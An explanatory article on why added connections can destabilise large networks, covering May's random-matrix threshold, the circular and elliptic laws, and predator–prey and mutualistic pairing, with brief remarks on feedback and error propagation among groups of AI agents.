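# Why more connections can destabilise a complex network, and what this means for groups of AI agents

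## Stability, feedback and the measures of connectedness

A network is a set of parts that affect one another, such as species in a lake, banks that lend to each other, or programs that exchange messages. It is stable, roughly, if it returns to its usual state after a disturbance. In 1955 the ecologist Robert MacArthur argued that extra links make a food web more stable, because if energy stops flowing along one path, it can flow along another. Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, reached the opposite conclusion in 1972. He found that a large network with links drawn at random almost surely becomes unstable once its size, density of links and link strength together pass a threshold, even though every part would recover if left alone.

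AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks and send each other messages. The question now comes up for them because their networks may become larger, faster and denser than the human ones they replace, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues. An agent that works as intended when tested alone may still contribute to harm in such a network.

### Equilibrium, disturbance and damping

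An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in if nothing disturbs it. A lake that holds a steady 1,000 trout is at equilibrium, even though individual trout hatch and die all the time. A disturbance moves the system off that state: anglers take 50 fish. Self-damping, written d, is the rate at which a part returns to equilibrium when left alone. If x is the distance from equilibrium (−50 in the lake), the simplest law of return is

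dx/dt = −d·x

where the left-hand side means the rate at which x changes. Setting d to 1 only fixes the unit of time. The distance then falls to 37% of its starting value after one unit and to 5% after three.

Real systems follow more complicated laws, but most of them behave much like this one close to an equilibrium. The resemblance may not hold farther away. In dx/dt = −x + x³, for example, the cube is negligible when x is small, so x shrinks to zero, but from any start above 1 the cube outweighs the damping and x grows without bound. The equilibrium at zero is locally stable, meaning that every sufficiently small disturbance dies out. It is not globally stable, which would require disturbances of any size to die out. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) describes global stability as very desirable and very hard to achieve in many systems.

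A system with several parts needs a table with a row and a column for each part. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of a small change in part j on the rate of change of part i. This table is the interaction matrix, or Jacobian, which ecologists usually call the community matrix. Its diagonal holds each part's effect on itself, so with self-damping at 1 every diagonal entry is −1. The other entries are the links. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) points out that "interaction matrix" means a different table in the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of interacting populations. That table becomes the Jacobian only after each row is multiplied by the abundance of its species.

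A disturbance can affect several parts of a system in different patterns. For example, all the parts may rise together, or one may rise while another falls. Certain patterns keep their proportions as they grow or shrink, and the rate at which each does so is called its eigenvalue. A pattern with an eigenvalue of −0.2 decays like e^(−0.2t), and one with an eigenvalue of +0.2 grows like e^(0.2t). Some eigenvalues come in pairs of the form p ± qi, where i is the square root of −1. The pattern then oscillates at a speed set by q, while the real part, p, gives the rate of growth or decay.

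The equilibrium is therefore locally stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and unstable if even one has a positive real part. When the largest real part is exactly zero, this test is inconclusive, as Chen and colleagues note, because stability then depends on the small terms that were dropped (the cube, in the example above).

### Two parts in a loop

The smallest network with any feedback in it has two parts:

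dx/dt = −x + ay
dy/dt = −y + bx

Here a is the effect of y on x, and b is the effect of x on y. To find the eigenvalues, suppose that both parts change at a common rate λ. The equations become (λ + 1)x = ay and (λ + 1)y = bx, and multiplying them together gives (λ + 1)² = ab. The eigenvalues are therefore

λ = −1 ± √(ab)

Each part alone has the eigenvalue −1 and is stable, but together they are unstable when ab exceeds 1. The product ab is the strength of the whole loop, because a push on x is multiplied by b when it reaches y and then by a when it returns to x.

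With a = b = 0.8, the eigenvalues are −0.2 and −1.8. The first describes a shared disturbance, in which both parts are displaced in the same direction. It decays slowly because each part helps sustain the other's displacement. The pair is stable, but 37% of a shared disturbance remains after five units of time, compared with less than 1% for a disturbance to an isolated part.

With a = b = 1.2, the eigenvalues are 0.2 and −2.2, so a shared disturbance now doubles about every 3.5 units of time. If x is displaced by 1 and y is left at zero, x first falls to about two thirds of its starting value after one unit, and an observer who stopped watching then would think the system was stable. But y has been rising in the meantime. From then on both grow, and x passes 1 again at about 3.5 units.

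With a = 0.8 and b = −0.8, the product is negative, so its square root is imaginary and the eigenvalues are −1 ± 0.8i. A rise in x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back down. This opposing feedback produces a faint damped oscillation. After a displacement of 1, x overshoots zero by only about 0.04 before it settles. Stronger opposing links would make the pair oscillate faster but never destabilise it, because the real part stays at −1. This holds only if x and y react to each other without delay.

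The sign of the product ab determines whether the loop is reinforcing. Two parts that suppress each other (for example, a = b = −1.2) form a reinforcing loop, because a fall in y lets x rise, which pushes y down further. The eigenvalues are again 0.2 and −2.2, but in the growing pattern one part now rises as the other falls.

Lewis Richardson's model of an arms race has the same form. Each country raises its armaments in response to the other's and holds them down because of their cost. A constant for hostility shifts the equilibrium without affecting its stability. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) shows that, for the equilibrium to be stable when reactions are instant, the product of the two countries' self-restraint coefficients must exceed the product of their mutual fear coefficients. When both self-restraint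 coefficients are 1, this condition is again ab < 1.

Simple programs can also get into loops of this kind, even when each one works as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two pricing bots on Amazon that in 2011 kept adjusting to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

### More parts, the same links

Now let n parts all reinforce one another, each link with weight 0.3. A single pair of them is nowhere near trouble, since its loop strength is only 0.09. But when all the parts are off by the same amount, each one receives 0.3 from every other part and loses 1 through its own damping. The rate for this shared pattern, which is the largest eigenvalue, is

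−1 + 0.3(n − 1)

| Parts | Links per part | Largest eigenvalue | What happens to a shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | falls to 37% in 1 unit of time |
| 2 | 1 | −0.7 | falls to 37% in 1.4 units |
| 3 | 2 | −0.4 | falls to 37% in 2.5 units |
| 4 | 3 | −0.1 | falls to 37% in 10 units |
| 5 | 4 | +0.2 | doubles every 3.5 units |

The system is stable with four parts and unstable with five, even though the fifth part and its links are no different from the others. Recovery slows as the system approaches this threshold, which gives some warning. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, makes the related point that the test for local stability doesn't show how quickly a system recovers, so two systems can both pass it while one recovers far more slowly than the other.

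Every other pattern in this network, meaning any in which the displacements add up to zero, decays at the rate 1.3, faster than a part alone. So the links help the network recover from most disturbances but weaken it against one, which is enough to make the network unstable.

The result does not depend on equal weights, which only keep the arithmetic simple. For large networks in which every link reinforces, *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) finds that stability depends on the row sum of the matrix, meaning a part's total incoming influence minus its self-damping. The example does assume that each new link leaves the old ones at full strength. If parts had to divide a fixed amount of influence among more links, the total would not grow in this way.

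### Connectance, degree and interaction strength

Picture five parts, A to E, around a table, each linked in both directions to its two neighbours and to nobody else. Five parts can form ten pairs, and five of those pairs have a link. Connectance, C, is the fraction of possible links that exist, so here it is 0.5. Degree, k, is the number of links a node has, so here it is 2 for everyone. (In a random network of n nodes the average degree is about nC. In one this small, (n − 1)C is the accurate figure.)

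If every link in the five-part ring reinforces with weight 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4, and the ring is stable. Adding links of the same weight between all the parts that are not neighbours raises connectance to 1 and degree to 4. The largest eigenvalue becomes −1 + 0.3 × 4 = +0.2, so the extra links alone have made the network unstable.

Average degree can mislead, however. If we remove all the links and connect A to each of the others, A becomes a hub with degree 4 and the rest have degree 1. This star has fewer links than the ring (four instead of five) and a lower average degree (1.6 instead of 2). Its largest eigenvalue is still −0.4, because the pattern that decays most slowly is concentrated on the hub, which moves twice as far as each of the others.

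Interaction strength, σ, is the typical size of one link's effect. It is the square root of the average squared effect, or the standard deviation around zero. Links of +0.5, −0.1, −0.3 and +0.1 give σ = 0.3, and so do four links of +0.3. The effects nearly cancel in the first set but add up in the second, so σ alone does not determine whether a network is stable. The lecture *Stability of large ecological communities* writes May's threshold as σ√(nC) < d. This threshold applies to networks in which positive and negative effects average out to zero.

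The effect of adding links also depends on what a link does. In the examples so far, a link adds a multiple of one part's displacement to another. In much of engineering, a link instead pulls two parts towards each other's value, and "stability" means that the group reaches agreement. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of control systems that include language models, treats agreement as the main notion of stability for groups of agents. The speed of agreement depends on an eigenvalue of a different matrix, the graph Laplacian, and adding links of this kind helps the group agree faster. With unit weights, the slowest disagreement decays at the rate 1.38 in the ring of five and at the rate 5 in the fully linked group. However, nothing in this arrangement pulls the group back if the value it agrees on is wrong.

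Groups that act in rounds, as agents exchanging messages often do, need one more measure, the spectral radius. Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, defines it as the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. Here, the matrix multiplies the disturbance in one round to give the disturbance in the next. A pattern shrinks if its eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, so every pattern shrinks if the spectral radius is below 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses this test in a model of false claims that pass between language-model agents. If each agent takes on 0.3 of every other agent's error and keeps none of its own, the spectral radius is 0.9 for four agents and 1.2 for five, so the limit is again between four and five agents.

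Opposing feedback no longer guarantees stability when the parts update in discrete steps. Consider a two-part system with a = 1.2 and b = −1.2, in which each part responds only to the other's last value. If x starts at 1, it goes to 0, then −1.44, then 0, then 2.07, and the swings keep growing. In continuous time, the same two links gave a pair that always settled.

### Three things called instability

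The examples so far all concern a small disturbance that grows. The test for that growth is exact, but it does not cover new errors, which can accumulate even when no existing disturbance grows. In a chain where every agent adds a random error of its own, the total error tends to increase with length even if no agent magnifies what it receives. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a case with language-model agents. Based on spectral radius, the chain should have been the most stable arrangement, but it accumulated roughly twice the error of the star and the mesh, and the actual ranking was the exact reverse of the predicted one. The result comes from one task, but new errors can accumulate in this way on other tasks too.

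Failures that spread need a different measure. Each part either works or has failed, and the reproduction factor is the average number of further failures that each failure causes early on. If it is above 1, the failure tends to spread. A locally stable network can still be open to this, because the failure of a whole part is not a small disturbance. Similarly, in the equation with the cube, x recovers from small pushes but does not come back if it is pushed past 1.

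The third case is a learning process that never settles. In the first two cases the parts respond by fixed rules, but agents that learn keep changing their rules, and each change alters the situation the others are learning from. Suppose two players each show a coin, one winning if the coins match and the other if they differ, and each drifts towards whatever would have won recently. Their choices can cycle indefinitely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Q-learning, in which a program learns from trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. A single Q-learner is sure to reach the best policy under modest conditions, but several Q-learners together can cycle without end. This can happen without anything breaking down or any quantity growing without limit.

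## The random-matrix result: more connections, then sudden instability

### The older view

Before 1972 most ecologists believed that complexity makes an ecosystem stable. Dunne, in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, traces the idea back at least to 1880. MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, tried to put a number on it. He called a community stable if an abnormal abundance of one species has little effect on the others. When a species becomes too common, many predators can share the surplus, and when it becomes scarce, its predators can turn to other food. So he measured stability by the amount of choice that energy has on its way up the food web:

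S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of energy that takes path i from the bottom of the web to the top. A single path gives S = 0, two equal paths give 0.69 and four equal paths give 1.39. Two paths that carry 90% and 10% give only 0.33, because most of the energy still takes one path. MacArthur inferred that Arctic communities, which have few species, can be stable only if those species have wide diets, while tropical communities can be stable with specialists.

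This is weaker support for the older view than it may seem. MacArthur thought it intuitive that a measure of stability should rise with the number of links, so he chose a formula for S that does. He did not derive the rise from any law of population growth. S also leaves out damping and feedback, so a web with a high S may still be locally unstable. In the same paper he did prove that populations settle to constant levels, but only by assuming that each population follows its food supply without lag or overshoot, which excludes much of the feedback that could unsettle them. MacArthur's shares also add up to 1, so each path carries less as the number of paths grows, whereas May set no such limit. A later conference poster, *Stability of large systems*, argues that both men were right in some sense, given suitable assumptions about how link strength scales with complexity.

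### Systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables

The first evidence against the older view came from engineering rather than ecology. *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (Gardner, 1968), a report from the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, studied linear systems in which each element was stable on its own. In 1970, Gardner and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby published a short computer study of how often such systems stay stable as more connections are added.

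They took systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables and gave every variable self-damping, averaging about 0.55. They then added links at random until each system reached a chosen connectance, and gave each link a random strength with a mean square of 1/3, the same as for numbers spread evenly between −1 and +1. The fraction of systems that were stable fell as connectance rose. The trend across the three sizes suggested to them that a large system would stay stable up to a critical connectance and then suddenly become unstable.

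Results from systems of ten variables are limited evidence about large systems. In *On the synthesis of general systems*, Weintraub and Makridakis (1971) found analytically that the probability of stability in linear systems with random entries falls exponentially with the number of variables. Nobody had yet worked out where the critical point lies, or how it moves with system size and link strength.

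### May's model

May built his random systems as follows.

1. Take n parts that rest at an equilibrium, without writing down the equations that produced it.
2. Give every part a self-damping of 1.
3. For every ordered pair of parts, let the one affect the other with probability C, the connectance. Otherwise the entry in the interaction matrix is zero.
4. Draw the strength of each existing link from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

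The interaction matrix is then J = B − I, where B holds the random links and I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Once drawn, the links stay fixed, so each J describes one specific system.

Ecologists normally write down equations for the populations, solve for an equilibrium and only then compute the matrix, which for a hundred species means thousands of unknown coefficients. May's insight, according to Allesina and Tang (2015) in *The stability–complexity relationship at age 40*, was to skip these steps and model the matrix directly. The idea came from physics, where random matrices had worked well as models of heavy atomic nuclei. But the model assumes that an equilibrium exists. Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Systems in Ecology*, list this as a separate hypothesis from the one that interactions are complicated enough to be treated as random.

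May's result is that for large n the system is almost surely stable if

σ√(nC) < 1

and almost surely unstable if σ√(nC) > 1. "Almost surely" means that the probability approaches 1 as n grows. This is the threshold given earlier, σ√(nC) < d, with d set to 1.

The proportion of random systems that are stable changes abruptly at the threshold. Nearly all are stable a little below it, and hardly any are a little above it. Within a particular system, adding links one at a time usually changes the slowest rate of recovery by small amounts, and nothing dramatic happens to the matrix at the threshold. May stated that the relative width of the transition zone shrinks as a power of n. Allesina and Tang tested this narrowing by simulation, using 200 random matrices at each setting and placing the threshold at σ = 1. They varied σ from 0.8 to 1.2 for 100, 250 and 500 species, and the probability of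 stability fell more steeply with each increase in size.

The formula can also be tested on Gardner and Ashby's much smaller systems. With a mean square strength of 1/3 and a damping of 0.55, the threshold is nC = 0.55² × 3, or about 0.9 incoming links per part. That is a connectance of 0.23 for 4 variables, 0.13 for 7 and 0.09 for 10. May reported that his formula and their computations differed by no more than 30% even for 4 variables, which is closer than expected for a formula derived for large n.

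May drew an ecological lesson from this formula. Two systems of equal size are about equally stable if they have the same σ²C, so a species that interacts with many others should do so weakly. If each part has four times as many links, for example, each link must be half as strong to keep the system at the same distance from the threshold. May thought many natural ecosystems show this tendency, but warned that the lesson was only qualitative.

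### Where the square root comes from

In the previous section's fully linked examples, every link pushed the same way, so the influence on a part grew in proportion to its number of links. In May's model, about half the links push one way and half the other, so most of the influence cancels out.

Leave out the damping for a moment and pass a disturbance once along the links. Part i receives the sum of bᵢⱼxⱼ over its incoming links, of which there are about nC. Suppose the typical displacement is s. Each term then has mean zero and variance σ²s². When independent random quantities are added, their variances add, so the sum has variance nCσ²s². Its typical size is the square root of that:

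σ√(nC) · s

One pass along the links therefore multiplies the typical size of a disturbance by σ√(nC). A part with 25 incoming links of typical strength 0.2 receives a push of about 1.0 × s. If all 25 links were +0.2 and all the displacements were equal, the push would be 5 × s.

After m passes the factor is σ√(nC) raised to the power m. If σ√(nC) is below 1, the disturbance fades even without damping. If it is above 1, the links can feed a disturbance faster than a damping of 1 drains it. But they do so only for some patterns. A pattern that changes sign at every pass, for instance, works with the damping rather than against it. In a large random matrix the patterns come with every possible timing, so some of them return almost exactly in step with the original push, and these are the ones that grow. (For parts that update in rounds and keep nothing of their old value, timing does not matter.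 There σ√(nC) is the spectral radius, and the threshold is again 1.)

This argument has a gap because it treats the signs as newly drawn at every pass, although the disturbance meets the same links repeatedly. If it goes round a short loop several times, its successive contributions no longer have independent signs. In a large network with many links per part, a random path seldom repeats a link soon, so the error should be small, but that needs proof. May's own justification was similar. He pointed to a method of the physicist Eugene Wigner, applied to the product of Bᴺ and its transpose, which gives the squared size of a disturbance after N passes.

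### The circular law

The circular law is a theorem about all the eigenvalues of a large n × n table of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/n. If each eigenvalue is plotted as a point, with its real part on the horizontal axis and its imaginary part on the vertical axis, the points fill a disc of radius 1 evenly as n grows. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, illustrates this with a single 1,000 × 1,000 table of normally distributed numbers, whose eigenvalues already form a nearly perfect disc. The shape of the distribution hardly matters, which is why May could leave the distribution of link strengths unspecified. Allesina and Tang get the same disc from numbers spread evenly over an interval.

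Getting from here to May's criterion takes two adjustments. An entry of B is zero with probability 1 − C and otherwise has variance σ², so its overall variance is Cσ². That is nCσ² times the variance in the theorem, and the disc therefore has radius σ√(nC) instead of 1. The damping then subtracts d from every eigenvalue, which moves the disc to the left without changing its shape. The eigenvalues of the whole system fill a disc with its centre at −d and its right edge at

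σ√(nC) − d

Adding links enlarges the disc without moving its centre. The system is stable as long as the whole disc lies to the left of zero, and it becomes unstable when the right edge crosses zero. Since the average of the eigenvalues stays at −d, links that slow the decay of some patterns must speed up the decay of others.

### One hundred parts

For n = 100, σ = 0.2 and self-damping 1, the radius is 0.2 × √(100C), or 2√C. This equals the self-damping at C = 0.25, which is the threshold.

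| Connectance | Incoming links per part | Radius of the disc | Rightmost eigenvalue | Growing patterns out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.63 | −0.37 | none |
| 0.20 | 20 | 0.89 | −0.11 | none |
| 0.25 | 25 | 1.00 | 0 | borderline |
| 0.30 | 30 | 1.10 | +0.10 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 1.41 | +0.41 | about 9 |
| 1.00 | about 100 | 2.00 | +1.00 | about 20 |

(The last column is the share of the disc's area that lies to the right of zero.)

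At C = 0.20, the slowest-decaying pattern takes about 9.5 units of time to fall to 37% of its starting size, compared with 1 unit for a part alone. At C = 0.30, the fastest-growing pattern doubles roughly every 7 units. The formula is exact only for infinitely many parts. With a hundred, the actual threshold varies from one random draw to the next, so the formula will wrongly predict whether some systems near C = 0.25 are stable.

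The instability comes from a very large number of weak loops acting together. No single pair of parts could cause it, because two links of strength 0.2 make a loop of strength 0.04, far below the limit of 1 for a pair. At C = 0.30, only one or two patterns out of a hundred grow while the rest decay, but that is enough to make the equilibrium unstable.

### What May argued and what others proved

May sketched his derivation in a footnote. He relied on Wigner's theorems about symmetric matrices, in which the effect of j on i equals the effect of i on j. May's own matrices are not symmetric, and he conceded that most of the known results did not directly apply to them. Hastings (1982) nevertheless called the criterion a theorem in *The May-Wigner stability theorem for connected matrices*.

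The circular law took decades to prove in full. According to Allesina and Tang, Jean Ginibre was possibly the first to propose it, in 1965, and Madan Lal Mehta proved it for normally distributed entries in 1967. Vyacheslav Girko studied the general case at length in the 1980s, Zhidong Bai extended the proof in 1997, and Terence Tao and Van Vu proved the most general version in 2010.

The circular law is enough to prove the unstable half of May's claim, because if the disc extends past zero, a fixed share of the eigenvalues must lie to the right of zero. It does not prove the stable half, because it only describes where the bulk of the eigenvalues lie. In a system of 1,000 parts, a single eigenvalue could lie far outside the disc, to the right of zero, without violating the law, and it would make the system unstable.

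Another theorem, about the largest eigenvalue rather than the bulk, is needed to exclude such strays. Bai and Yong-Quan Yin published the essential step in 1986. If the link strengths have mean zero and a finite fourth moment (the average of their fourth powers), then for large n every eigenvalue lies within or very close to the disc. The fourth-moment condition excludes distributions in which rare links are enormously strong, and Allesina and Tang think biologists can safely assume it holds. The mean-zero condition is much more restrictive and is discussed in the next section.

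Joel Cohen and Charles Newman had already shown that some conditions of this kind are necessary. Their paper, *The stability of large random matrices and their products* (1984), studies whether, in the long run, a disturbance shrinks or grows by a steady factor per step in systems that draw an entirely new table of links at every time step. They worked out when large systems like this are stable, and they constructed counterexamples to claims by both May and Hastings. The counterexamples show that the criterion does not hold as generally as May and Hastings had claimed, but they do not undermine the later theorems, which apply to a fixed table under stated conditions.

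May's formula can fail even in his own setting, with a fixed table, if links are scarce. A network with no closed loops is stable however strong its links are, because a displacement can never return to the part it came from. Suppose each part has half an incoming link on average, so that nC = 0.5. A large random network of this kind has about an 82% chance of having no closed loops. According to the formula, it should almost surely be unstable once σ exceeds 1.41, but at least 82% of such networks are stable even if σ is a million.

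The formula therefore needs many links per part as well as many parts. The lecture *Stability of large ecological communities* states the condition as nC tending to infinity and suggests keeping nC above 10 in simulations. In Allesina and Tang's plot for 1,000 species with exactly 7 interactions each, the eigenvalues fill a shape like a four-pointed star rather than a disc.

### Do blocks help?

May also concluded that systems are more likely to be stable when their interactions are arranged in blocks. He used Gardner and Ashby's computations to compare two ways of connecting 12 species. If links at 15% connectance can run between any of the species, he wrote, the probability of stability is essentially zero. If the same number of links is confined to three separate blocks of 4 species, each block has a connectance of 45%, and 35% of the resulting systems are stable. He noted that many natural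 ecosystems have this block structure.

His own formula gives the blocks no such advantage, because nC is 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 for the whole community and 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 for a block. With Gardner and Ashby's link strengths, σ√(nC) is 0.77 in both cases. This is well above their damping of 0.55, so both arrangements would almost surely be unstable if they were large. The blocks' advantage must therefore come from their small size.

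Separate blocks cannot influence each other, so the community is stable only if all three blocks are. An overall probability of 35% therefore means that each block has about a 70% chance of being stable. A block of 4 has so few links that it often contains no dangerous loop. But the advantage disappears as the community grows. Ten blocks of 4 would all be stable only 3% of the time, and 25 blocks about once in 6,000 draws. Making the blocks larger doesn't help either, because the formula then begins to apply to each block.

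May's figure of "essentially zero" for the unorganised community's probability of stability also looks too low. In his model, whether one species affects another is independent of whether the second affects the first, and a count of the possible networks shows that about 7% of those with 12 species and 15% connectance have no closed loop. These are all stable, as are many networks whose loops are weak or opposing, so the true probability must be higher than 7%. Gardner and Ashby's computations stopped at 10 variables, so May presumably guessed his figure from the trend. In this example, blocks therefore raised the probability of stability by less than May thought, and perhaps only slightly.

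Below the threshold, splitting a network into small blocks can make instability more likely. Suppose a network of 1,000 parts is dense enough for the formula to apply and has σ√(nC) = 0.9. It is very likely to be stable. If we split it into many small blocks, each with the same σ√(nC), every block has some chance of containing an unusually strong short loop. With enough blocks, at least one will probably be unstable.

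Ecologists have continued to suspect that modules (groups of species that interact mostly with one another) stabilise ecosystems, and Stuart Pimm had examined the idea by 1979. But in 2015 Allesina and Tang still listed the effect of modules among the unsolved problems. They illustrated it with two modules of 500 species, with connectances of 0.5 and 0.3 inside the modules and 0.05 between them.

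The variance argument gives a partial answer for such a community if its links have mean zero. A part in the denser module has 250 incoming links from its own module and 25 from the other, while a part in the sparser module has 150 and 25. If the two modules' mean squared displacements are u and v, one pass along the links turns them into σ²(250u + 25v) and σ²(25u + 150v). The largest factor by which both can grow together is 256σ². If the same links ran at random through the whole community, each part would have 225 incoming links and the factor would be 225σ². The radius of the disc is the square root of this factor in each case, so it is about 7% larger with the modules. The modules make the community slightly closer to instability because the denser one is nearer to the threshold than the average. If both modules had the same size and density, they would not change the radius.

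## How the signs and pairing of connections move the threshold

May's threshold depends on the assumptions that positive and negative effects balance on average and that one part's effect on another is unrelated to the effect in return. Few real networks meet both conditions. A fox gains from rabbits and harms them, while a bee and a flower each gain from the other. If either assumption fails, the threshold can rise or fall substantially.

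### Links that come in pairs

Let ρ be the correlation between the effect of i on j and the effect of j on i. When strengths average zero, ρ is the average of the product bᵢⱼbⱼᵢ divided by the average square of a single entry. It is 1 if the two effects are always equal, −1 if they are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and 0 in May's model. A part in a large network can belong to many two-part loops, and ρ measures whether those loops are reinforcing on average.

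In 1988 the physicist H. J. Sommers and three colleagues worked out the effect of ρ on the eigenvalues. Write R for σ√(nC), the radius of May's disc. The disc becomes an ellipse with the same centre, −d. Its half-width is R(1 + ρ) and its half-height is R(1 − ρ). This is the elliptic law, and it changes the condition for stability to

σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < d

Baron derives the ellipse by examining one part at a time, and a simplified version of his argument gives its right edge. Suppose a constant push holds part i at a displacement of 1. Part i then pushes each neighbour j with strength bⱼᵢ, and j moves by bⱼᵢ/D. Here D is the effective damping of j, meaning its resistance to a steady push once its own neighbours have reacted. Part j in turn pushes back on i with strength bᵢⱼbⱼᵢ/D. Over all neighbours, these return pushes add up to ρR²/D, which either weakens or strengthens the damping of i. In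 a large random network every part has about the same effective damping, so

D = d − ρR²/D

Disturbances that return by longer routes pass through links with independent signs, as in May's model. The network therefore becomes unstable when R reaches D, rather than d. Substituting D = R into the equation gives d = R(1 + ρ), the threshold above. When ρ is negative, D is larger than d because the neighbours' reactions provide extra damping.

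As with the circular law, a proof of stability must also rule out stray eigenvalues. O'Rourke and Renfrew (2013) did this for large n in *Low rank perturbations of large elliptic random matrices*, again assuming that the strengths have mean zero and a finite fourth moment.

Negative pairing helps stability only if parts react continuously. If they update in rounds and keep nothing of their old values, stability depends on the spectral radius, which is the distance from zero to the farthest eigenvalue. O'Rourke and Renfrew show that this radius approaches R(1 + |ρ|), so pairing makes the network less stable whatever its sign. A negative ρ makes the ellipse of eigenvalues tall instead of wide, but a tall ellipse reaches just as far from zero as a wide one.

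### Predators, prey and mixed communities

In *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang applied the ellipse to networks with specific types of relationship between species. In their predator–prey networks, the two effects in a pair always have opposite signs. In their mixed networks, both effects have the same sign, and each pair is equally likely to be mutualistic (both species gain) or competitive (both lose). The strengths come from the same distribution in every case, so reshuffling the numbers could turn one type of network into another, and any difference in stability must come from the pairing.

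If the strengths are normally distributed, their average size, ignoring sign, is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The two sizes in a pair are independent, so their product averages 0.64σ². This makes ρ about −0.64 for predator–prey networks and +0.64 for the mixture. In the earlier example with n = 100, σ = 0.2 and C = 0.25, R is exactly 1. The number to compare with a self-damping of 1 is then

- 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 for predator–prey links, which is stable by a wide margin
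- 1.0 for independent links, which is borderline
- 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 for the mixture, which is unstable.

A predator–prey network can have about 7.6 times as many links per part as a network with independent links before it becomes unstable, while the mixture can have only 37% as many as the independent network. Allesina and Tang checked the formulas by simulating 1,000 matrices for each setting. With C = 0.1 and a self-damping of 4σ, the largest networks with at least an even chance of stability had 58 species for the mixture (the formula gives 59), 168 for independent links (160) and 1,201 for predator–prey links (1,211).

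The formula also covers communities with several kinds of pair, as real ones have. If three quarters of the pairs are predator–prey and the rest belong to the mixture, ρ is −0.32 and the number in the example is 0.68. If the two kinds are equally common, ρ is zero and May's original threshold applies.

The shape of the distribution now matters, although it made no difference in May's model. Strengths spread evenly between two limits have fewer values near zero than normally distributed ones, so ρ for predator–prey links becomes −0.75 and the number becomes 0.25. *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* also considers a distribution with many weak links, for which ρ is −0.41 and the number is 0.59. Allesina and Tang concluded that weak interactions can destabilise a predator–prey network, contrary to what most ecologists believed. But they compared distributions with the same σ, so the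 one with more weak links also has more very strong ones, and weakening every link would still make the network more stable.

They also argued that a predator–prey network can be stable at any size if predators and prey are tightly coupled. This is true, but the coupling must become tighter as the network grows. With σ = 0.2 and 2,500 links per part, for example, R is 10 and ρ must be below −0.9. Any fixed ρ above −1 still leaves a threshold, though a higher one, and the threshold disappears only if every pair is exactly equal and opposite. The calculation also assumes that predators choose prey at random, and food-web models with more realistic structure were less stable in their simulations.

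### When most links push the same way

Suppose now that every link is positive, as in a purely mutualistic community. The average link in the example has strength 0.16, and the average part has 99 × 0.25 = 24.75 incoming links. If all the parts are displaced by 1, each receives a push of

24.75 × 0.16 = 3.95

against a self-damping of 1. The effects add up instead of cancelling, as they did in the small reinforcing networks of the first section. The largest eigenvalue is about 2.95, so a shared disturbance doubles roughly every quarter of a unit of time.

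This eigenvalue is an outlier, far from all the others. If the average link strength is m, the average matrix entry, counting missing links as zeros, is Cm. O'Rourke and Renfrew proved that when this average is not zero, one eigenvalue lies near nCm, before subtracting the damping, and the rest stay in an ellipse. Baron's correction for pairing raises the 3.95 to about 4.07 here. The correction becomes negligible in larger networks if link strengths stay the same.

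The outlier grows in proportion to nC, while the ellipse grows with the square root of nC. The table uses the formulas in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, with normally distributed strengths, n = 100 and σ = 0.2, where σ is the typical size of a link before its sign is fixed. Each figure must stay below the self-damping of 1 for the network to be stable.

| Links | C = 0.10 | C = 0.25 | C = 0.50 | C = 1.00 |
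|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Independent | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| All competitive | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Mixture | 1.04 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 3.27 |
| All mutualistic | 1.58 | 3.95 | 7.90 | 15.80 |

The values in the competitive row stop rising before C = 1. When all the links are negative, the outlier eigenvalue moves far to the left, where it cannot cause instability, so the ellipse determines stability. At C = 1 every species suppresses every other, so most of the suppression is uniform and affects the outlier. Only the variation in strength widens the ellipse. At C = 0.5 the missing links make the suppression more uneven, which widens the ellipse and leaves the community farther from stability than at C = 1.

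The product of the two effects in a pair is positive for both mutualism and competition, so it can't distinguish them. But a loop of three mutualistic links reinforces a disturbance, while a loop of three competitive links opposes it. The preprint of *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* conjectures that this is a reason the two kinds of network differ in stability. In mutualistic networks, pairing a strong effect with a weak one in return made no difference to stability, though other ecologists had thought it stabilising.

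A network can have a dangerous outlier without being entirely mutualistic. According to Baron, the outlier separates from the ellipse once nCm exceeds R. With 25 incoming links per part, each either +0.2 or −0.2, this happens when about 60% of the links are positive. With 100 links per part, 55% is enough. When links are biased this way, May's formula can wrongly suggest that a network is stable. For example, in a network of 100 parts with C = 0.25 and links of ±0.1, of which 80% are positive, σ√(nC) is only 0.5, which looks safe. But the average link is 0.06, so the outlier reaches 1.5 before damping and the network is unstable.

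### A collective drift or an irregular pattern

The outlier and the ellipse produce different kinds of instability. The outlier's pattern displaces every part by nearly the same amount, so when it grows, the whole network drifts in one direction. When a pattern at the edge of the ellipse grows, some parts rise while others fall, usually with oscillations, though there are none if the links are perfectly symmetric.

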